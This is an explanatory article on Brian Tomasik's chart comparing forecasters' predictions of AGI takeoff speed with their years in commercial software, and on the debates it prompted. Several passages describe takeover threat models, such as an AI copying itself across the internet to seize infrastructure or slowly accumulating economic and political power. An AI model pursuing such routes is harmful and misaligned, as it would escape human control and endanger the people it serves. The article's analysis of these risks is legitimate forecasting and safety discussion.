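# Brian Tomasik's chart of AGI takeoff predictions against years in commercial software

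## Tomasik's case for a slow takeoff

Brian Tomasik's chart of AGI takeoff predictions is a scatter plot of named people. One axis shows how suddenly each person expected artificial intelligence to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The other shows Tomasik's rough estimate of how many years that person had worked on commercial software. People with more years of this work tended to expect a slower change. Tomasik, an American essayist, published the chart in 2014 on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering. That year he also wrote a much longer argument for expecting a slower change.

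Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. "Takeoff" is the passage from about that level to AI far beyond human ability. In a hard takeoff, or "foom", this passage is too fast for society to respond or for rival projects to compete. In a soft takeoff, which Tomasik also calls "slow", AI spreads through society gradually and several projects stay at comparable levels. There is no agreed boundary in years between the two. The December 2024 version of the reference entry *AI Takeoff* describes a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades, and Tomasik treats the distinction as a matter of degree. An "intelligence explosion" is accelerating growth in AI ability once AI systems do the work of improving AI, and it can still be slow in calendar time.

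The speed of a takeoff is a separate question from when human-level AI arrives, though the two are easily confused. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom thought human-level AI might take up to a century, with superhuman AI following shortly after. Tomasik also thought it could take a long time, giving about a 75% chance of human-level AI within roughly 300 years, barring major disasters. Even if they had agreed on the date, they could still have disagreed about how far AI would advance in the year after it.

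By 2014 the dispute over takeoff speed was several years old. The best-known exchange was a long series of blog posts between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky thought a single project could find a deep insight, start improving itself and get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate improvements spread across an economy whose members trade with one another.

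Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, provided terms for the argument. "Optimization power" is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and "recalcitrance" is how strongly the system resists further improvement. The speed of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Bostrom thought that effort would surge around the human level and that resistance might well be low there, so he mostly favored the view that there would be an intelligence explosion.

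Tomasik writes mainly about how to reduce suffering, including that of wild animals and possible digital minds, and he is interested in AI because it might affect how much suffering there is in the far future. EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* lists him as a software development engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013.

For a long time Tomasik leaned towards Yudkowsky's picture. He says this was because he respected Yudkowsky's opinions and hadn't thought hard about the details. In early 2014 a friend challenged him, arguing that computing power is a severe constraint on human-level minds, so advances would come slowly and spread through society instead of staying with one team. Tomasik read more of the AI literature and came to think the friend was probably right. He had already finished his four years at Microsoft before he changed his mind, and he credits the change to the friend and the reading,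 which is relevant to the chart he later made.

### Small steps, hardware and detail

He set out the new view in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group he co-founded. He first wrote it in May 2014 and last updated it in January 2019. Much of his case is historical. He argues that almost all AI innovations have moved in tiny steps. Even neural networks developed in stages, from the perceptron through multi-layer networks and backpropagation to deep networks. A groundbreaking advance in machine learning might cut error rates by half, which is commercially valuable but far short of the many orders of magnitude that a hard takeoff seems to need. Outside AI, he finds one good counterexample, nuclear weapons, which he suspects is an outlier.

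Tomasik thinks secrecy wouldn't change this much. A government might run AI development like the Manhattan Project and hide its progress, but the researchers would still add abilities a little at a time.

Tomasik also expects hardware to limit the speed of a takeoff. Theorists have a design for an optimal general intelligence, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, but most AI researchers think it useless in practice because running it would take an astronomical amount of computation. So even someone who found the perfect algorithm would need vast hardware, approximations, or both before it worked in the real world. He makes a similar argument about data. In his experience, a learning algorithm matters less than the data it trains on, and his example is Google, which handles obscure searches and misspellings well because so many users have already typed them. If gains come from data, he reasons, then hardware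 limits them, and hardware generally grows steadily. That last step is the weakest, because one project's share of hardware could jump even if the total grows steadily, a possibility he takes up only in his answer to Bostrom.

Tomasik's argument closest to the chart is that big systems depend on getting many details right. He quotes Hanson, who recalled that in his nine years in AI he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" among reasonable options. Hanson thought that getting lots of small things right matters more for most big systems. He thought a project could pull far ahead in learning overall only by getting ahead in hundreds of separate types of learning, and that a small team would struggle to do this. Tomasik also cites a classic software engineering paper by Fred Brooks. "No Silver Bullet" argued that no single development in technology or management promised even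 a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Tomasik guesses that Microsoft Office, which is far simpler than a mammal's brain, takes thousands of developers.

Brooks's argument may not apply to AI, because he was writing about human programmers and their tools, and a machine that writes software may not share their bottlenecks. Yudkowsky raised a more direct objection in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He pointed out that DeepMind had reused little of the fine-tuning in existing Go programs, and that one architectural idea had let it overtake competitors who had worked on such details. A similar DeepMind system had also learned dozens of Atari games without being specialised for each one. Tomasik called this a good point but attributed AlphaGo's success to the simplicity of Go, where a program can see the whole board and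 list every legal move. He noted that the Atari system scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* until researchers added a form of curiosity, which he counts as one more small tweak. His answer holds only if a single general system is much less likely to master messy real-world work than to master Go.

Tomasik found another argument, from the writer and computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, especially convincing. Hall argued that an AI working alone to improve itself to the point of world power would have to outpace the entire world economy of seven billion people, with all their capital and natural resources. It would do far better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needs, as ambitious humans do. Tomasik could think of two ways around this. An AI might devise a strategy for domination that no human has thought of, which he doubted, or it might copy itself across the internet, which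 he took more seriously. Even a human-level AI that could spread copies of itself might seize control of infrastructure without rapid self-improvement. He thought this more plausible than a takeover by foom, so his argument for a soft takeoff was not an argument that AI is safe.

### Two growth equations

Many people expect a hard takeoff because they think everything changes once AI systems can improve themselves. Tomasik puts that thought into two equations, where I(t) is the intelligence of AI systems at time t. While humans do the building, the rate of progress is some constant level of human engineering ability, c:

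dI/dt = c, which gives I(t) = I₀ + ct

Here I₀ is the starting level, and intelligence rises in a straight line. Once the systems design their own successors, the rate depends on how intelligent they already are:

dI/dt = kI, which gives I(t) = I₀e^(kt)

Now growth is exponential, and an exponential curve eventually overtakes any straight line.

Tomasik's first reply is that "eventually" can be a long time, depending on the constants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that intelligence starts at 100, human engineers add 10 points a year, and self-improving systems have k = 0.05, or growth of about 5% a year. In the first year the self-improving systems gain about 5 points, half of what the engineers would have added. Their yearly gain doesn't reach 10 points until about year 14, and their total catches up only after about 25 years, when both curves are near 350. If k were 0.5, the self-improving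 systems would be ahead from the first day. The outcome depends on whether kI₀, their initial growth rate, is larger than c, the engineers' constant rate, and Tomasik estimates neither. His reply shows that exponential growth need not be sudden, but not that it would in fact be slow.

Tomasik suspects a small k because it is usually easier to improve something far dumber than you than something as smart as you. Human engineers already read and rewrite the source code of today's AI systems, and they are much smarter than those systems. So if outside intelligence drives the growth, AI should be exploding now, and progress should get harder later, when the systems have nothing smarter to copy. He compares AI to a company that is chasing the market leader, and so knows what to aim for and can take the leader's products apart.

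He also doubts the second equation's assumption that progress is proportional to intelligence, since problems may get harder as the solvers get better. Hanson's example is chip design. Computers made engineers far more productive for decades, but Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistor counts, did not speed up, because the design tasks got harder too. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rose along with optimization power. If recalcitrance rises exactly in proportion to I, it cancels the I on the right-hand side and growth becomes linear again.

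The shift from the first equation to the second need not be sudden. Tomasik suggests a scale on which human intelligence is 1 and an AI that can build smarter AI is 2. Smart people using ordinary software tools have already reached 1.1, and better tools will take them to 1.2 and 1.3. On that view, self-improvement has been going on for years with humans in the loop, and human-level AI would join a process already under way.

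### Bostrom's arguments, and what Tomasik concedes

Tomasik wrote his section on growth before he had seen Bostrom's fourth chapter, and was surprised to find the same reasoning and the same dI/dt notation there. He then added replies to six of Bostrom's arguments, saying he was playing devil's advocate.

Bostrom suggested that an AI might cross a threshold, become able to read with understanding, and suddenly absorb the contents of the internet. Tomasik asks why AI would not have started reading sooner. Before an AI that reads like a ten-year-old, there would be one that reads like a six-year-old and had already read whatever it could, and before that a cruder one that had read text people simplified for it, because companies deploy products at scale as soon as they see modest gains. Tomasik's reply seems to me too strong only if reading ability arrives all at once, and in that case Bostrom's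 argument assumes the sudden jump it was meant to explain.

Bostrom thought that funding for hardware might rise sharply once a system had proved itself by reaching the human level. Tomasik accepted that funding could multiply by 10, or perhaps by 50 in an all-out arms race. But 50 times the hardware would turn one human-level AI into 50, which isn't obviously a revolution. He also expected the increase to come well before the human level, since companies and armies would be unlikely to ignore an AI that was close to it.

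Bostrom also argues that a single project could pull ahead even though the outside world may have more research capability in total, because little of that capability goes into the project's system. Tomasik answers with the example of IBM's Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. About 15 people took some four years to build it, using tools that millions of others had built, and it was a far smaller leap than the one a project would need to take over the world. Tomasik doesn't know how many people the larger leap would need, and he identifies this as a main point of contention between the two camps. That seems right, since someone should expect a hard takeoff if they think fifteen people could do it, but not if they think it would take a hundred thousand.

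Tomasik concedes that Bostrom might be right. Yudkowsky argues that the brains of a village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same design, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference in what a mind achieves. Tomasik calls this one of the strongest arguments for a hard takeoff. The speed of digital minds troubles him most. They could run much faster than biological ones, and their owners could copy them. He imagines a human-level AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. In the second equation, with k = 0.05 per year of thinking, a doubling that takes 14 years of thought would take this AI about 12 hours by the clock.

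That figure holds only if everything else speeds up too, including chip factories and experiments. Tomasik cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that it wouldn't, because the parts of a system that can't improve themselves become bottlenecks. Following Hanson, he adds that faster minds might raise output once rather than permanently raise its growth rate. He also points out that any rich and technically able group near the frontier would have fast digital minds of its own. This last point gives a reason to doubt that one project would leave the others behind, but no reason to think that humans could keep up with any of them. A soft takeoff is usually defined as having both a gradual pace and several competitors, and a world with many very fast AI projects would have only the second.

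Tomasik's "soft" takeoff is faster than the word suggests. He expected the passage from human-level AI to AI much smarter than all of humanity to take "at least years if not decades", and less if hardware became many orders of magnitude more efficient. He thought it pretty improbable that it would take only months, days or hours. He later put the probability of a "Soft AGI takeoff" at 70% in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, a table he was still revising in 2016 or afterwards. He describes most of the table's figures as quick intuitive guesses. The 70% is less confident than his arguments might lead one to expect.

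### Why he published the chart

Tomasik's chart extends these arguments about AI to the people who forecast it. Hanson's and Brooks's claims are basically about building large systems, where the details dominate, the work takes longer than anyone planned, and single insights seldom rescue it. If they are right, people who have spent years building such systems should have noticed. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik admits that his estimates for new coding projects, even ones much like those he had done before, were often wrong by a factor of 2 and sometimes by 4 or even 10. He wanted the software axis to capture a feel for the complexity and practicalities of making software work.

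Tomasik said on Essays on Reducing Suffering that he wanted people to think about how AGI would probably develop, so that they could shape it better. He didn't offer the chart as proof that takeoff would be slow. He also worried that if the people warning about AI tied their warnings to a sudden takeoff, and it turned out to be gradual, the public might remember them as having cried wolf. Talking openly about a soft takeoff beforehand would help avoid that.

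The caveat Tomasik marked as most important was that the chart was no reason to stop worrying, because a rogue AI can take off slowly. His example was the world economy, which already improves itself and moves in directions that no single person chose. Machines could become useful trading partners, then outcompete humans in business, then accumulate political influence, without any sudden leap. He thought shaping the path of AGI was arguably the most important thing altruists could work on, whatever the speed of takeoff.

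## How the chart was made and what it shows

Tomasik made the chart in a few hours, mostly from what he already knew. A few examples had given him a hunch that people with long careers in software were less likely to expect a hard takeoff, and he drew the chart to see whether others fit the pattern. He sent out no questionnaire, though people often call the chart a survey. He began with the people whose views on takeoff he knew best, and he wrote on Essays on Reducing Suffering that his sample was "not at all random".

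Tomasik says he chose people based only on whether he could clearly identify their view of takeoff and their years in industry. His notes now cover 23 people, including himself. Among them are Bostrom and Hanson, company founders such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and working programmers little known outside the field.

### Placing people on the takeoff axis

Tomasik meant the vertical axis to cover only the takeoff after AI reaches human level. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, expected a soft takeoff up to human level and a hard one afterwards, so he belongs on the hard side.

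Tomasik placed most people using something they had said or published, but he describes no scale for turning a statement into a position on the chart. This hardly matters for the physicist Max Tegmark, since a takeoff of "hours or seconds" is hard on any scale. It matters more for Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on an AGI design called OpenCog. In 2010 Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds. In 2011 he wrote that systems built on OpenCog's design very likely had the properties needed for one. By 2014 he thought a takeoff in five minutes was pretty unlikely and expected a "semi-hard" one, in which AI would take a few years to go from slightly below human level to massively superhuman, with people and institutions involved. By some definitions that is a soft takeoff, and it isn't far from Tomasik's own prediction of "at least years if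 not decades".

Some people on the slow side disagreed with Yudkowsky about more than the speed of takeoff. Matt Mahoney, a programmer, argued that automating the rest of the work people get paid for would take $1 quadrillion or decades of global effort, with no shortcut through self-improvement. His argument is as much about reaching human-level AI as about what happens next. Monica Anderson, who has worked on AI and language software, thought that machines at or below the human level were easy and imminent, but that "seriously superhuman logic-based godlike AI is impossible", which rules out the usual kind of takeoff at any speed. Dean Horak, a software veteran, expected people to take up AI through wearables and implants, so that it would be part of them by the time it reached the human level.

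The axis also combines speed with competition, so it has no clear place for someone who expects a very fast takeoff with many competing projects. Tomasik suggests in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay that duration may not be the most useful way to divide the scenarios. He thinks it matters more in practice whether a few developers or society as a whole will control how AI turns out.

Tomasik had no statement from Musk about takeoff speed. He inferred that Musk expected a hard takeoff because Musk predicted human-level AI within a few years and was very worried about what would follow. This inference is weak by Tomasik's own standards, since he insisted that the date of human-level AI is a separate question from takeoff speed, and he thought that a slow takeoff could be dangerous too.

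The chart includes Eric Baum, whose view Tomasik took from Peter McCluskey, another person on the chart. McCluskey's assessment was that "Baum predicts a slow takeoff". Tomasik thought, but wasn't sure, that McCluskey had based this on *What Is Thought?*, Baum's 2004 book.

### Counting the years

Tomasik mainly wanted to capture the difference between people who build concrete, real-world systems and people who analyse AI mathematically or philosophically. Builders work in universities as well as in companies, but he counted only commercial software because it was a more objective variable. He accepted that it was also less relevant. Another reason, which he called weak, was that academics don't always write software to be robust, to handle growth or to serve many real users.

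Even so, counting the years took a lot of judgement. Gates worked full time at Microsoft for about 33 years, from 1975 to 2008. Tomasik reasoned that much of Gates's attention went to business rather than to building products, and "arbitrarily" gave him around 20 years. With 33 years, Gates would have been among the most experienced people on the chart and, because he expected a fast takeoff, an even clearer exception to its pattern.

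Tomasik seems less sure about management in Musk's case. Musk spent a few years founding the web company Zip2 and later X.com, and Tomasik didn't know how much of that time went into software. Tomasik thought managing software projects should arguably count, because managers also learn how complex the work is and how long it takes. Goertzel's total of over a decade likewise comes from the years he spent leading AI companies, when he wasn't always programming.

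Tomasik raised the figure for Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI. He estimated that Altman, who was 30 in mid-2015, had left Stanford at 23, which implied seven years in industry. He then added a few more years because Altman had been coding all his life. This fits Tomasik's aim of capturing a feel for software, but programming as a teenage hobby isn't commercial work.

Tomasik gave more weight to the kind of work than to the employer. Baum had spent about 15 years as a research scientist outside universities by the time his book came out, but most of that work looked academic, so Tomasik reduced the figure. J. Storrs Hall was a systems programmer and then a computer systems architect at a Rutgers University laboratory between 1980 and 1997. Tomasik counted those years, about 16, because the work appeared to be non-academic even though it wasn't strictly for industry. Both decisions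 are reasonable, but the "objective" variable therefore depended on how he read people's CVs.

### Corrections

Tomasik invited readers to send corrections and to suggest new people, including themselves. Mark Waser, who had worked in software for 31 years, told Tomasik by email where to place him on the chart. William Hertling, a developer since 1995, confirmed that Tomasik had placed him correctly.

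The best-documented change concerns Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had co-written an article with Goertzel arguing that an intelligence explosion was probable. The article didn't settle how fast superintelligence would arrive, but Loosemore had said in conversation that he expected it to be rapid. Tomasik gave him 28 years of professional software work. In 2019 Loosemore wrote to say that he had remembered an earlier commercial program, which raised the total to 32 years as of 2014. He also suggested that his view of takeoff should be at about the same level as Goertzel's, and Tomasik moved him. This probably took him from "rapid" towards "semi-hard", in which case both changes brought him closer to the general pattern.

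The table gives 12 of the 23 people, in rough order of experience.

| Person | View of takeoff | Years in commercial software | Source for the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Horak | Gradual, with AI becoming part of people | 37 | Published statement |
| Richard Loosemore | Rapid, later about the same as Goertzel | 32, originally 28 | Conversation, then private message |
| Matt Mahoney | Decades of effort, with no shortcut | 30 | Published statement |
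| Bill Gates | Extremely powerful very quickly | About 20, cut from 33 | Public remarks |
| Ramez Naam | Not "in the blink of an eye" | 13 | Publications |
| Ben Goertzel | "Semi-hard", over a few years | Over 10 | Publications |
| Robin Hanson | Slow, unconvinced by foom | At least 3 | Publications |
| Elon Musk | Hard | A few | Inference |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Hard | About 2 | Publications |
| Max Tegmark | "Hours or seconds" | No figure; sold two programs while at school | Report of his book |
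| Nick Bostrom | Superhuman AI soon after human-level AI | None | Publication |
| Paul Christiano | Sudden, unforeseen leap very unlikely | None; still a graduate student | Published statement |

### The pattern and its exceptions

Horak, Anderson, Mahoney, Hall and Naam, a novelist who used to work at Microsoft, all had more than a decade of experience and were sceptical of a hard takeoff, which fits the general pattern. Goertzel and Loosemore were in between. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and Tegmark, among the best-known people predicting a hard takeoff, had a few years of experience at most.

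Gates is the clearest exception among the veterans. According to Tomasik, Gates didn't disagree much with Musk or Bostrom, and thought AGI would become extremely powerful very quickly once people worked out how to build it. Altman is harder to classify because he wrote that progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", but also that it might be so gradual that people would barely notice it. Tomasik thought Altman took a fast takeoff seriously but wasn't sure of it.

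There are more exceptions among people with little commercial experience. Nikola Danaylov, who hosts a podcast about the future, had none as far as Tomasik could tell, and called a soft takeoff "the more likely path". Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, had none either. He thought it very unlikely that "rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments" would catapult AI to superhuman levels. That does not rule out a fast takeoff that people see coming, so he may be less firmly on the slow side than the others.

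Hanson is an exception partly because of how Tomasik counted. Tomasik didn't know whether Hanson's work at Lockheed's AI centre from 1984 to 1989 was academic or applied. The only work he was sure counted was some consulting Hanson did for Xanadu, a hypertext company, from 1988 to 1991. Counting both jobs would give Hanson about seven years, still far fewer than the veterans.

If Tomasik had drawn the chart at the end of 2013, when he already had the same four years of experience at Microsoft, his own point would have been near the hard-takeoff end.

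People on the chart with little or no time in commercial software were divided over how fast takeoff would be. Those who had spent decades in it usually expected a slow takeoff, but there are only a handful of them. Waser and Peter Rothman each had about 30 years in software, but Tomasik's notes don't describe either man's view in words.

Tomasik computed no statistics from the chart and said that doing so would have required him to be more selective about whom he included. He meant it as a "transparent presentation of many anecdotes". Every point has a name, so readers can decide which ones to trust. He called the chart "not particularly trustworthy" and thought a proper survey of AI experts would be more useful.

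### Who was left out, and how the chart grew

Tomasik left out two obvious candidates. He omitted Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, because he couldn't tell whether or for how long Vinge had worked on commercial software. He omitted Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, because he didn't know where to put Kurzweil's view of takeoff.

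Tomasik left Vinge out and disclosed that he suspected Vinge would be an outlier, especially if his academic computer science counted. The omission may still make the pattern look tidier. Tomasik also didn't apply the rule very strictly. He was also unsure about McCluskey's career history, but included him because McCluskey had worked on many concrete software projects.

The chart had 16 people in early January 2015, when readers began discussing it online. They included Musk, Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but probably not Gates. Tomasik's summary of Gates's position closely matches remarks Gates made at the Boao Forum on 29 March 2015. According to the AI research firm Emerj, Gates said there that his views on the risks of AI weren't very different from Musk's, and brought up Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If Gates was missing from the early version, it had a cleaner pattern than the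 later one, because he was the most prominent veteran who expected a fast takeoff. Altman's entry seems to date from mid-2015 or later, since Tomasik worked out his experience from his age at that time.

The total later reached 23. The last dated changes in Tomasik's notes are the ones Loosemore asked for in 2019. In 2026 Tomasik still listed the chart on his site, directly after his long essay on AI.

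## Rival explanations of the pattern

On 4 January 2015 Nancy Lebovitz posted a link to the chart on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss rationality and AI. Some readers replied that years of software work teach people something true about AI, while others thought the work biases them. Others suspected that software experience explained little of the pattern, because the people at the two ends of the chart also differed in age and outlook, and because Tomasik had chosen whom to include.

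### What builders might know

The simplest explanation is that people who build software know something relevant. One commenter said the lesson of a long career in software is that complex things take longer than you expect, even after you allow for this, and that some never work at all.

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik also noted that adding people to an engineering project brings diminishing returns, and he expected an AI that split its work among many machines to lose some effort to coordination too. He thought startups exist partly because they have less old software to maintain than big companies and so can innovate faster. A large AI might likewise find it hard to make radical changes to itself. It could run something like its own startups to try bolder designs, but moving the old system over to them might still take a while. Anyone who has maintained a ten-year-old program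 has met this problem, which may be unfamiliar to someone who has only theorized about AI.

A commenter called HungryHobo argued that programmers are among the first to use whatever programmers invent. When someone finds a better way to analyse code, it soon goes into languages, libraries and development tools. So by the time an AI came close to human level, most of what could help it write software was "already going to be part of the suites of tools" that human programmers had. HungryHobo added that better tools had never made the job easy, because people responded by asking for more complicated software.

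Tomasik later added HungryHobo's sentence about tools to his essay, in reply to Bostrom's argument that an AI's work on itself would eventually outweigh that of its human engineers. He thought the point would hold even if a government took over AI research and kept it secret, because its developers would still have tools of almost human ability. As a precedent for machines helping people keep up, he cited the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when an automatic circuit breaker stopped a downward spiral that was moving too fast for humans to follow.

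Another commenter objected that a human-level AI would have human abilities on top of everything computers already do better. It could check every line of a program, trace every place that might call a function and note why each variable exists, without getting bored or losing track. Tomasik answered that people could give these jobs to narrower programs. Someone else pointed out that the first human-level AI might be a huge neural network with no better working memory than a person's, so it would have to take notes as people do. Neither answer settles much about how fast AI would improve. HungryHobo's argument is a good reason to think human programmers will be well equipped just before human-level AI arrives, but the speed of improvement afterward depends on how hard the next improvements are.

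A toy model in the thread illustrates this, using IQ as a stand-in for an AI's ability. Suppose an AI starts at 100 and takes one day to gain a point. If every later point also takes a day, it reaches 200 in 100 days. If each point instead takes 4% longer than the one before (an invented figure), the step from 200 to 201 takes about 50 days, and the climb from 100 to 200 takes about 3.4 years. Experienced developers may have a good sense of how quickly progress gets harder when humans do the work. In this model, though, the 4% is the slowdown left after the AI's growing ability has offset part of the added difficulty, and in 2015 nobody had worked on a system from which they could learn that figure.

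One participant thought LessWrong readers were dismissing the chart too easily because many of them favoured a hard takeoff. This person imagined a similar chart plotting belief in a single neural code across the whole cortex against years spent in neuroscience. If the belief faded with experience, they argued, that would be a reason to be more sceptical of it. The critic in the exchange agreed, but didn't think that 16 people chosen by an unstated method could establish the relationship in Tomasik's chart. The comparison also makes the chart's evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because neuroscientists study the brain, whereas most people who worked on commercial software before 2014 weren't working on AI.

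Tomasik questioned whether experience beyond the first few years adds much insight. If it doesn't, Horak's 37 years should count for little more than Tomasik's four. The chart should then show a drop over the first few years and a flat line after that, and the difference between 10 and 30 years of experience wouldn't matter.

### Musk, Goertzel and the wrong skill

Mark Friedenbach, another LessWrong commenter, thought something had gone badly wrong if Elon Musk was on the inexperienced side of the chart and Ben Goertzel on the experienced side. He considered Musk the more reliable judge of how long engineering projects take. He thought nearly all of Musk's controversial bets on new technology in payments, solar power, electric cars and space transport had succeeded. Goertzel had also founded companies based on his own predictions, but Friedenbach said they failed.

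Friedenbach didn't mean this as a slight, since Goertzel was one of the AGI researchers he respected most. Goertzel's company Webmind had started at about the same time as Google, with similar products and long-term research interests. Friedenbach thought the difference between the two companies lay in execution and near-term focus. Years in the industry don't measure either, and someone who misjudged projects for a decade would still be counted as having ten years of experience on the chart.

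Tomasik called Friedenbach's point a good one and added it to his page, at first treating it as a question of commercial versus academic work. Friedenbach replied that he had meant skill at planning and carrying out plans. Tomasik now says on Essays on Reducing Suffering that he may agree about Musk, because Goertzel's timeline "predicts AGI development way too soon", but that he thinks Goertzel understands cognition more deeply. His reason for possibly agreeing is odd, since he himself records Musk predicting human-level AI within a few years. Predicting dates well also wouldn't show that someone can judge what happens after human-level AI, which is what the chart's vertical axis is about.

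The objection still matters for the pattern. If the horizontal axis measured success at delivering engineering projects, Musk would move far to the right but remain among those who expect a hard takeoff. Gates would presumably also be far to the right, so the two best-known builders on the chart would both be exceptions.

### How experience could mislead

Experience in software might also make people worse at judging takeoff. A LessWrong commenter argued this using Bostrom's terms "recalcitrance", a system's resistance to being improved, and "optimization power", the effort applied to improving it. Software developers meet recalcitrance every day, so they can easily imagine an AI struggling to improve itself. But none of them had seen the optimization power of a strong AI, because no such AI existed. They would therefore expect slow progress based on the half of the problem they knew.

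Tomasik suspected that 10 to 50 times more funding could make AI research at least 10 times faster. He also thought that within a few decades there might be more digital minds than living humans, and that they might not need sleep and would concentrate wholly on their tasks. A developer may have watched a team of 200 people struggle with a deadline, but nothing in an ordinary software career resembles such a workforce.

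Roman Yampolskiy, who is on the chart and had worked mainly in universities, gave Tomasik a blunter explanation, writing that "being too close to something prevents you from actually seeing the big picture". Whenever he asked Uber drivers whether self-driving cars worried them, they either said no or didn't know what he was talking about. When he asked rooms full of accountants about blockchain and smart contracts, he got blank stares.

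Yampolskiy's examples are about people whose work a technology might replace. Driving a car teaches very little about how to automate driving, whereas writing software teaches something about how people improve software. The analogy is closer for a programmer who has never worked with AI. But an accountant's blank stare doesn't show whether the accountant is wrong, and Yampolskiy did not compare these workers with people outside their trade, who may worry just as little.

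One answer in the thread to the claim of bias was that veterans clearly understand one of the two relevant variables, recalcitrance, while newcomers clearly understand neither, yet the veterans get called biased. This is a good answer, though knowing only one variable can sometimes make a forecast worse. Suppose recalcitrance and optimization power are both ten times what a newcomer assumes. The newcomer's two mistakes cancel, so the predicted speed is right. A veteran who corrects only the recalcitrance will expect progress at a tenth of its actual speed. But we have no particular reason to expect the newcomer's mistakes to cancel, and a veteran who knows about the second variable can try to allow for it. Tomasik, who spent four years at Microsoft, wrote at length about how fast digital minds might run and still thought a soft takeoff more likely.

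### Age

Someone in the thread asked how the chart would look with age on the horizontal axis. Tomasik guessed that it would look "more like a teepee", with the strongest belief in a hard takeoff among people in the middle. He reasoned that Yudkowsky, Musk and Bostrom would move to the right, but that they were still younger than the software veterans.

The commenter imuli looked up the birth years and found a clear correlation among the nine people whose dates came up on the first page of a Google search, with younger people expecting a harder takeoff. imuli then found more dates and made a fuller plot, in which the relationship was a bit less striking. Tomasik links to this plot and notes that it leaves out some of the people he added later. The plot has the same weakness as his own chart, since it mostly reuses the same people and placements on the takeoff axis.

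Age and experience are hard to separate because age limits how many years someone can have worked. Anyone with 30 years of software work in 2014 had started by 1984 and was probably at least 50. Altman was too young to have had such a career. Separating the two would require many older people who had done little commercial software, and the chart has few. One is Hanson, who was already working in Lockheed's AI centre in 1984 but has only a few years that clearly count as commercial. He expects a slow takeoff, so he fits an age pattern better than an experience pattern. Christiano, a graduate student who doubted a sudden leap, fits neither pattern, and neither does Gates.

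Even a solid link with age could have two explanations. People might expect a softer takeoff as they get older, or people born earlier might have expected one all along. Tomasik suggested following individuals over time to find out, and another commenter thought this was the only sensible method with so few people. The chart's notes contain a little evidence of this kind. Goertzel sounded more open to a hard takeoff in 2010 and 2011 than in 2014, Loosemore asked for a softer position in 2019, and Tomasik had changed his mind in 2014. All three moved toward a softer takeoff, but they were also getting older, gaining experience and reading other people's arguments, so it's unclear which of these changed their views.

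### Two camps

Tomasik himself suggested another possible explanation in a table that divides futurists into two rough camps. The first includes MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Bostrom worked. The second includes Humanity+ and similar transhumanist organisations, which promote using technology to extend human abilities.

| | MIRI and FHI | Humanity+ and similar groups |
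|---|---|---|
| More likely kind of takeoff | Hard | Soft |
| Chance that AGI harms existing humans | High | Lower |
| Most impressed by | Elegant mathematics | Messy, complex systems |
| Typical age | Mostly 20s and 30s | Relatively more in their 40s and 50s |

Tomasik warned when introducing the table that all generalisations are false, and he didn't say where the people on the chart belonged in it. He wrote that each side often thinks the other badly misunderstands AGI, that MIRI worries the transhumanists will speed AGI up, and that the transhumanists worry MIRI will turn the public against AGI researchers. He thought each side had blind spots and should move somewhat towards the other.

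If people take their views on takeoff partly from those around them, two camps are enough to produce the chart's pattern. For example, suppose eight imaginary people are scored from 0 to 10 on how hard a takeoff they expect. Four are in a young camp, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 years in software and scores of 8, 9, 9 and 8. The other four are in an older camp, with 21, 22, 23 and 24 years and scores of 2, 3, 3 and 2.

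The usual measure of a straight-line relationship is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. It is calculated by multiplying each person's distances from the average on the two axes, adding up these products, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. In both the young and older camps, the products are 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, which add up to zero. The correlation within each camp is therefore zero, so expectations there show no overall trend towards a harder or softer takeoff with more years in commercial software.

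For all eight together, the averages are 12.5 years and a hardness of 5.5, and

r = −240 / √(810 × 74) ≈ −0.98

The pattern is almost a perfect straight line, but all of it comes from the gap between the two camps. In effect there are only two data points, which a straight line will always fit.

Comparing people within the same camp is the obvious remedy, but it could hide a real effect. Years of working with messy code may draw someone to the second camp. Experience would then change people's views partly by changing whom they listen to, and a comparison within camps would remove that part of the effect. Views on takeoff may also come before career choices, since someone who becomes convinced of a hard takeoff has a good reason to join MIRI.

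### Selection

The first objection in the LessWrong thread was that 16 people was a very small sample and that Tomasik's way of choosing them had probably biased the result. Tomasik agreed that the objection had some merit. He had started from a hunch based on a few examples, and he wouldn't have bothered with a comparison he didn't expect to be interesting.

It would be easy to measure the dots on the early chart and calculate the correlation, r, but the result would be very weak evidence on whether chance explains the pattern. The usual test assumes that the cases are independent and picked at random. With 16 such cases from a population where the two variables are unrelated, r falls beyond about 0.50 in either direction only 5% of the time. Tomasik didn't pick people at random, and they weren't independent, since some of them had debated, worked with or written about one another. The examples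 that suggested the idea were also presumably among the points that would be used to test it.

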